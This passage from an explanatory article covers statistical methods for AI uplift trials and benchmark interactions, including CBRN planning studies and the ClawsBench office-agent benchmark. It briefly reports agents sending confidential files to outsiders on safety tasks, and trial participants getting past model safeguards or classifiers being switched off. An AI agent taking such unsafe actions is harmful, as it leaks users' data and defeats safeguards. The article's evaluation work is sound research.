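| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Model minus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search first** | 30 (search) | 54 (model) | 24 |
| **Model first** | 50 (model) | 42 (search) | 8 |

The average of the two differences is 16. The practice effect cancels because it favours the model in one group and search in the other. Carry-over affects only the group that had the model first, so half of it remains in the average (20 − 8/2 = 16). Comparing only the first-week scores gives the correct 20, but it discards half the data and loses the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

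In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the drug to leave the body before the second period. Waiting helps much less when people carry over knowledge, although giving them unrelated tasks in the two periods can reduce the carry-over. Separate arms are safer if carry-over is likely to be large.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants alternated between working with and without LLMs on successive tasks over two months, while the other 47 stayed in one condition. Some of the ten may have learned biology or research methods from the models and applied that knowledge later in the control condition, which would make the measured gain too small. But this bias can't have been large on most of the tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the control score was 0.051, so even if all of it came from carry-over, the gain would be understated by only about 5 points.

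Crossovers can include more than two conditions. Gong and colleagues had every pair use all four tools, each on a different topic, and set the order with Latin squares, grids in which each item appears once in every row and column. Ten pairs completed each combination of tool and topic, so no tool benefited from having the easiest topic. The researchers also spread the combinations as evenly as they could across the four positions in the order. This balances the effects of practice but, as in the two-week example, does not by itself remove carry-over.

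#### Creating a plan and revising one

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial with 527 participants. Non-experts wrote plans for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The trial had three groups, with 35 to 49 people per group for each type of attack.

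| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossover** | Plan without the model | Revise with the model |
| **Control only** | Plan without the model | Absent |
| **Treatment only** | Plan with the model | Absent |

The design separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain when people create a plan from scratch with the model. It is measured by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who worked without the model on day 1. Pooling the other two groups for this comparison roughly doubles the number of control participants. Revisionist uplift is the gain when people use the model to improve an existing plan, measured as the crossover group's change from day 1 to day 2.

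The generative estimate is sounder than the revisionist one. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the revisionist estimate also includes whatever a second day of work would have added. If average scores rose from 4 to 5 with the model and would have risen to 4.6 without it, the model added 0.4 rather than 1. Bringing the control-only group back to revise without the model would have measured the gain from the second day alone.

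Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one score rose significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, in both comparisons. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Requiring both comparisons gives some protection against mistaking the benefit of a second day for a benefit of the model. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the model without the missing group.

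The trial tested one pre-release model, so there is no need to divide credit among several models. But the paper describes the groups without the model as having a search engine "instead". If the people with the model could not also use a search engine, the generative comparison is v({M}) − v({S}), which understates what the model adds for someone who has both.

### Being offered a model and using it

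Participants who are assigned access to a model decide how much to use it. In the *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* trial, total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the people with LLMs never uploaded an image. Comparing the arms as assigned gives an intention-to-treat estimate, which measures the effect of access and includes people who ignored the model.

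The effect of use is larger when some people ignore a helpful model. Researchers can estimate it as

effect of use = effect of access / (share using the model in the treatment arm − share using it in the control arm).

If access raises success by 15 percentage points, and 80% of the treatment arm and 5% of the control arm use the model, the effect of use is 15/(0.80 − 0.05) = 20 points. This estimate applies to people who use the model when they have access and don't otherwise. It assumes that access affects success only through use, and that nobody uses the model only when told not to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of access as the main result and the effect of use as a check. Researchers also have to define use in advance, because someone who asks one question in eight weeks has barely used the model.

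The right estimate depends on the decision. The effect of access is suited to forecasting what happens when a product is released to the public, provided the public would use it about as much as the participants did. A determined attacker would probably use any model that helped, so the effect of use is more relevant to assessing misuse.

Comparing heavy users with light users does not measure the effect of using a model, because people may use it more when they are struggling. In the laboratory trial, people who used LLMs more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but heavier use by struggling participants could have hidden a benefit.

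The trial's "per-protocol" analysis doesn't measure the effect of using LLMs either. It included the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and found cell culture success of 79.7% in the LLM arm and 62.5% in the arm without LLMs (P = 0.025). A participant in the LLM arm could qualify by attending enough sessions and doing a single web search, so the result describes people who stayed in the trial, whether or not they relied on the models.

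Low use also makes it hard to measure one model's effect within a bundle. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, and only 11% of participants used it, so removing it could have changed average accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points. The finding that Opus 4 had no significant effect on the results is therefore weak evidence about how much it helps someone who uses it.

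### Control groups that use AI

Researchers can usually keep a trial drug from the control group, but control participants in an LLM trial can easily use a chatbot on their own. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in LLM trials for this reason. If a fifth of the control group secretly use a comparable model and get its full benefit, a true uplift of 20 points will be measured as 16. Participants can also tell people in another arm what they learned from a model, especially if they share a classroom or office.

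People in treatment arms may use other chatbots too, even though they should have only the tested model. Checking only the control group would miss this. It matters most in a comparison with a free model, where the expected difference may be just a few points.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gave participants laptops that blocked unapproved LLMs, messaging apps and email, and also blocked LLMs at the network level for the control arm. Four of the 76 control participants still reported using AI, each in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for high scores.

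The practitioners in the interviews also suggested staggering the arms' schedules and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Some would then remove rule-breakers from the data. But people who cheat may be unusually motivated or unusually stuck, so removing them makes the arms less alike. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and also report the result with rule-breakers excluded.

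### Models that change during a trial

A long trial gives participants more realistic practice, but the model may change before the trial ends. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model began refusing many more requests while the team was preparing its study, and the earlier version was no longer available. If the whole treatment arm gets an update at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants in the same arm have different versions at the same time, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment.

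Some trials allow these changes to keep conditions realistic. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Neither model could have helped with work participants had already finished, so the trial is a fair test of access to whatever the three companies offered that summer but does not measure the effect of either new model well.

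Safeguards can change the treatment in the same way. The laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A trial report should state which safeguards were active as well as the model version.

The practitioners want companies to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Where that is impossible, researchers can log which version produced each response. If they add an arm for a new model partway through, they should compare its participants only with those randomly assigned to other arms during the same period, since later recruits may have more experience with AI and the web may have changed.

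## How interactions limit claims about the model's share

If a study reports that "the model contributed 30 points," people might score more or less than 30 points lower without the model, depending on how the researchers calculated the 30 points and how the model interacts with the other components.

### Credit and the effect of withholding

The two extreme cases from the leave-one-out discussion show how much credit and prediction can differ. In both, a model and a tool together raise success from 0% to 60%.

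| | Model only | Tool only | Interaction | Model's Shapley value | Loss from withholding the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect substitutes** | 60 | 60 | −60 | 30 | 0 |
| **Perfect complements** | 0 | 0 | +60 | 30 | 60 |

The Shapley value gives the model 30 points of credit whether the tool can do the same work alone or is useless without the model. Withholding the model would change nothing in the first case and would eliminate the entire gain in the second. A company that knew only the Shapley value could not tell whether withholding the model would have any effect.

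The interaction supplies the missing information. With two components, the Shapley value averages what the model adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last, and those two gains differ by exactly the interaction. So

loss from withholding the model = Shapley value + ½ × interaction,

which gives 30 − 30 = 0 for the substitutes and 30 + 30 = 60 for the complements.

With more components, the Harsanyi dividends serve the same purpose. Removing a component removes every dividend that involves it, while the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the components involved. In the Lean study, the dividends involving compiler feedback were 41.5, −12.5, −7.25 and 2.75. They add up to 24.5, the drop from removing feedback, whereas the Shapley value of feedback was 32.5.

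Public health researchers have long faced the same gap between the share of deaths attributed to a cause and the share that removing it would prevent. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, divided oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan between smoking and chewing betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. They attributed 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone, 27.1% to the interaction and 34.7% to neither. Splitting the interaction equally would give betel quid 32.1%. Yet ending betel chewing would cut deaths by 45.6%, because it would also prevent all the deaths that required both habits.

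#### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Ending smoking instead would cut the deaths by 46.8%. The two reductions add up to 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3% of the deaths. Epidemiologists call each reduction an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. It is the public health version of a leave-one-out effect, and adding these fractions together double-counts in the same way.

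With enough risk factors, their attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%. Lee and Wu give the example of deaths from oesophageal cancer, for which a global study estimated attributable fractions of 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%. Assuming that the factors occur independently and their effects multiply, Lee and Wu calculate that the five together account for about 75% of the deaths.

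*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats this overlap as an opportunity, since a disease with several causes can be prevented in several ways. Similarly, if an attack requires both a model and code execution, restricting either one stops it, and a company can choose the restriction that inconveniences legitimate users less. If either one is enough for the attack, the company has to restrict both.

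Fractions can also fail to add up without any interaction, when each uses a different baseline. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The standard formula gives 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, but the two exposures together cause only about 44% of cases. This happens because each fraction is calculated as if everyone else had only the background risk. Using the actual population's risk as the baseline gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct total. Uplift figures with different comparison arms can mislead in the same way.

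### Points and ratios

The interaction between smoking and asbestos was positive when measured in percentage points but negative when measured as a ratio. The same reversal occurs in this hypothetical experiment, where the model helps people both with and without search.

| | Model off | Model on | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search off** | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |
| **Search on** | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2 |

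The model's contribution is larger with search than without it when measured in points, but smaller when measured as a ratio. The additive interaction is 40 − 20 − 10 + 2 = +12 points, so the model and search are complements. The multiplicative interaction is the model's ratio with search divided by its ratio without search, 2/5 = 0.4. A value below 1 means that the two together achieve less than the product of their separate ratios. Two reports could therefore truthfully reach opposite conclusions about whether search makes the model more useful, depending on which measure they use.

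The interaction has a different sign on each scale because the scales imply different expected scores for the cell with both components. If the gains added, that cell would score 20 + 10 − 2 = 28%. If the ratios multiplied, it would score 2 × 5 × 10 = 100%. Any score between these two, including the actual 40%, gives a positive interaction on the additive scale and a negative one on the multiplicative scale.

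If both components raise success, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Suppose the baseline score is a, the model alone adds x and search alone adds y. Without additive interaction, the score with both is a + x + y. Without multiplicative interaction, it is (a + x)(a + y)/a, which is larger by xy/a. The score can't match both formulas unless x or y is zero. VanderWeele and Knol consider it uninteresting to report that an interaction exists on some scale, because this shows only that both factors have an effect.

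Even two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model helps more with or without search. The model multiplies successes by 5 without search and by 2 with it, but it cuts failures by 8% without search (from 98% to 90%) and by 25% with it (from 80% to 60%).

#### Which scale to use

VanderWeele and Knol show why percentage-point differences suit public health decisions. They imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but giving the doses to the second group cures five extra people instead of three. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the 2007 STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies, which describe a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate for public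 health and clinical decisions.

An effect that multiplies risk or success by the same ratio in two groups can still be much larger in absolute terms in one of them. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of factor V Leiden, a mutation that raises the risk of blood clots about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by roughly the same factor in women with and without the mutation. The mutation still matters when choosing a contraceptive, because women who have it start at a much higher risk and the same ratio therefore causes many more clots per woman. Similarly, a model that doubles everyone's success rate would add 1 percentage point for novices who start at 1% and 20 percentage points for trained people who start at 20%.

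The best argument for ratios is that they may carry over better to new settings. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses in which results varied significantly between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences and 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that differences in statistical power might explain this. An evaluator who needs to apply a trial's result to a population with a different starting rate could make predictions on both scales and see how much they differ.

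Ratios also don't show how the components compare with each other. Someone who reads that the model multiplies success by 5 without search and by 2 with it can't tell that search alone (20%) is more useful than the model alone (10%). VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative interaction, and preferably the risk in every cell.

#### What an interaction reveals about the mechanism

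The model and search can have a positive interaction even when people don't use them together. Suppose a task has a design stage and a building stage, and both must succeed. The model only raises the chance of a good design, from 20% to 40%, and search only raises the chance of building it correctly, from 25% to 50%. Overall success is 5% with neither, 10% with either one and 20% with both, so the additive interaction is +5 percentage points. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with a cancer that develops in two stages. To find out whether people combine the tools, researchers have to look at the logs or score the stages separately.

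### Ceilings in ClawsBench

A large negative interaction may mean that two components help in the same way, or only that the test left no room for the second one to help. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) report results in *CLAWSBENCH* that could fit either explanation. Their benchmark has 44 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. They varied two additions to the scaffold: "skills", which are files that explain the commands for each service, and a "meta prompt", which is a page of instructions with five safety rules and five rules for completing tasks.

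The table gives the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenClaw scaffold on the 20 tasks that do not test safety, with five attempts per task.

| | Skills off | Skills on |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta prompt off** | 8% | 55% |
| **Meta prompt on** | 62% | 58% |

Skills add 47 points to the bare setup and the meta prompt adds 54, but together they add only 50. The interaction is 58 − 62 − 55 + 8 = −51. The 47 and 54 that Li and colleagues list as main effects are simple effects measured from the bare setup. The main effects are 21.5 points for skills and 28.5 for the meta prompt.

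If the two gains had been additive, the agent would have scored 109%. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, at least 9 points of the negative interaction were unavoidable, but this limit cannot explain the other 42 points. Li and colleagues call the result "consistent with a task-difficulty ceiling". Since scores level off around 60%, this would mean that the agent can solve some tasks with either addition alone but cannot solve the rest even with both.

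#### Evidence for overlap and for a ceiling

The skills files and the meta prompt overlap. With neither, between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps, usually because the agent never discovered the tools. Li and colleagues call this an "information floor". The skills files list the commands, but the meta prompt also names several of them in its instructions on where to save documents and how to send messages. The agent could therefore learn from either one that the tools exist, so one can substitute for the other in that part of the gain.

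The results also suggest a ceiling. With both additions, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw passed 22 of the 44 tasks in at least 60% of attempts and never passed 16 others. Only six tasks fell in between, so few were at a difficulty where a little more help would visibly change the results. But the ceiling is specific to particular agents, because only two tasks were never passed by any agent in the 33 conditions that the researchers tested.

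To judge the size of the interaction, suppose each addition independently rescues a fixed fraction of the attempts that would otherwise fail. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the meta prompt cuts failures from 92% to 38%, and skills cut them to 45%. Together they would leave 92 × (38/92) × (45/92) = 19% failing, for a success rate of 81%. Independent help would therefore produce an interaction of −28 percentage points without any overlap. The remaining −23 points, the gap between 81% and the observed 58%, need another explanation, such as overlap or tasks the agent cannot do.

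The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows no such gap. In OpenClaw it scored 0% with neither addition, 22% with skills, 26% with the meta prompt and 39% with both. If the two additions helped independently, the expected score with both would be 42%. This favours the ceiling explanation, because the second addition still helped an agent that had room to improve. However, a weaker model may also need to read the same information in two forms, while a stronger one can work out the commands from a brief mention. Each success rate comes from only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for the 39% runs from 21% to 57%.

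#### How harder tasks would tell

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by using tasks that are harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro but still within its reach. Suppose the agent solves none of the new tasks without the additions and 30% with either one alone. If the additions are substitutes, the agent should still solve about 30% with both. If they help independently, it should solve about 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Tasks that are too hard wouldn't help distinguish the explanations, because the agent would score zero in all four cells and the interaction would also be zero.

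The researchers would have to choose these tasks using runs separate from the main experiment. If they picked the tasks on which each addition alone had scored badly in that experiment, some of those low scores would be due to chance. The cell with both additions would then look better by comparison, even if the additions were perfect substitutes.

Deleting the tool names and commands from the meta prompt would test the overlap more directly. If the prompt's success rate then fell from 62% to nearly 8%, most of its gain would have come from information that the skills files also provide.

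Ceilings can also limit what a test shows about the model. With both additions, five of the six models in OpenClaw scored between 53% and 63%, with no statistically significant differences among them. Li and colleagues suggest that scaffold design accounts for more variation than model choice on these tasks. But a benchmark with few tasks of intermediate difficulty can hide real differences between models, and the researchers had refined the additions on the same tasks. Similarly, an uplift trial will find almost no uplift, however capable the model is, if people with search alone already solve every task that participants can realistically solve.

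#### An interaction that no change of scale removes

ClawsBench also measures how often agents take unsafe actions, such as sending confidential files to outsiders, on its 24 safety tasks. Flash-Lite in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold did so in 0% of attempts with neither addition, 13% with the meta prompt, 48% with skills and 33% with both. The meta prompt raised unsafe actions by 13 percentage points without skills and lowered them by 15 with skills. This is probably because an agent with neither addition can't find the tools it would need to do damage. The prompt makes that agent capable of harm, but has a restraining effect when skills have already made the agent capable.

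VanderWeele and Knol call this a crossover interaction. Its direction is the same in percentage points and ratios, because an effect that raises the rate on one scale also raises it on the other. The interaction is significant (p = 0.003), but the intervals for the 48% and 33% overlap, so the fall is less certain. VanderWeele and Knol describe one test that accepts a crossover only if the 90% interval for one effect is entirely above zero and the interval for the other is entirely below. When a crossover is real, an average can't replace the two separate effects, because the right decision differs between the settings.

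### Matching the number to the decision

In the experiment where the model raises success from 2% to 10% without search and from 20% to 40% with it, an evaluator could justify reporting any of at least four figures for the model's contribution.

| Decision | Estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Release to attackers who already have search** | Model's simple effect with search on | 20 points |
| **Planning for the worst case** | Total gain from the bundle | 38 points |
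| **Comparing components** | Main effects, equal here to Shapley values | Model 14, search 24 |
| **Forecasting use where 90% of people have search** | Weighted average of simple effects | 18.8 points |

A release decision should be based on what the model adds to the tools that likely attackers already have. Suppose all of them have search, and a company restricts any model that adds 15 points or more for them. The model adds 20 points for people with search, so the company should restrict it. If the company used the main effect of 14 points, it would release the model, because that average gives equal weight to people without search. The list of tools needs a date, since attackers' tools change as better free models come out.

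Someone preparing for the worst case needs to know that attackers with the full bundle succeed 40% of the time, and the 38-point gain measures how much that bundle has changed the threat. Sometimes a smaller combination is the worst case. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher with the meta prompt alone than with both additions, and Liu's small agent did better with tools alone than with all five scaffold parts. Planners should find the highest-scoring combination and confirm its score with new runs.

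Averages are useful when nobody knows which other components will be present. A developer choosing which of several tools to improve might reasonably rank them by main effect or Shapley value.

A decision can also concern a different time from the experiment. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well participants use an AI now with how well they would use it after several years of practice. Every figure in the table describes current use. If people learn to combine the model with search more effectively, the 40% will rise, and so will the model's simple effect, even if the model stays the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to state the population, task, setting and AI system to which a finding applies, and to treat a single study as evidence about that configuration only.

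### The objection that no unique share exists

Critics of attribution can object that the model's share does not exist as a measurable quantity. In the same experiment, the bundle adds 38 points, of which 8 come from the model alone, 18 from search alone and 12 only when both are present. The four scores do not determine how to divide those 12 points. Crediting them all to search gives the model 8 points, or 21% of the gain. Crediting them all to the model gives it 20 points, or 53%. The Shapley value splits them equally and gives the model 14 points, or 37%.

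The Shapley value is the only split that satisfies the four axioms, but its equal division of the 12 points comes from an axiom rather than the experiment. Lee and Wu do not divide the interaction between smoking and betel quid into a share for each, and leave the question to further research.

Researchers can report the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the factors. VanderWeele and Knol do this for smoking and a genetic variant linked to lung cancer. They attribute 51.4% of the joint effect to smoking alone, 0.8% to the variant alone and 47.8% to their interaction. Splitting the interaction equally would credit the variant with about a quarter of the joint effect, and readers could not tell that the variant has almost no effect in people who have never smoked.

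A stronger reply is to fix the question first. "How many fewer attackers would succeed if we withheld the model and they kept search?" has one answer, 20 percentage points, because it specifies which two scores to subtract, so nobody has to divide the 12 points. The objection is therefore valid against a statement such as "the model accounts for 37% of the gain", but not against a difference between two stated arms. But a trial designed for one question may not contain the cells needed for the next decision.

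If researchers publish the score for every cell, readers can use the results for decisions the researchers did not anticipate. Anyone with the four scores can calculate the simple effects, the main effects, the interaction on either scale and any split of the credit. Publishing them all also gives a company more figures to choose from, so evaluators should still name the main comparison before they see the results. Full publication is not always possible. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often omit important details of their methods for safety reasons, and that 3 of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely to be published at all. A table of success rates would usually reveal much less than the tasks or the participants' answers, so a company could often publish the table and keep the rest confidential.

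Many decisions do not require a single figure. The model adds between 8 and 20 points, depending on whether people have search. It would exceed a limit of 5 points in both settings and a limit of 25 in neither. The company has to find out which tools attackers have only if its limit is between 8 and 20.
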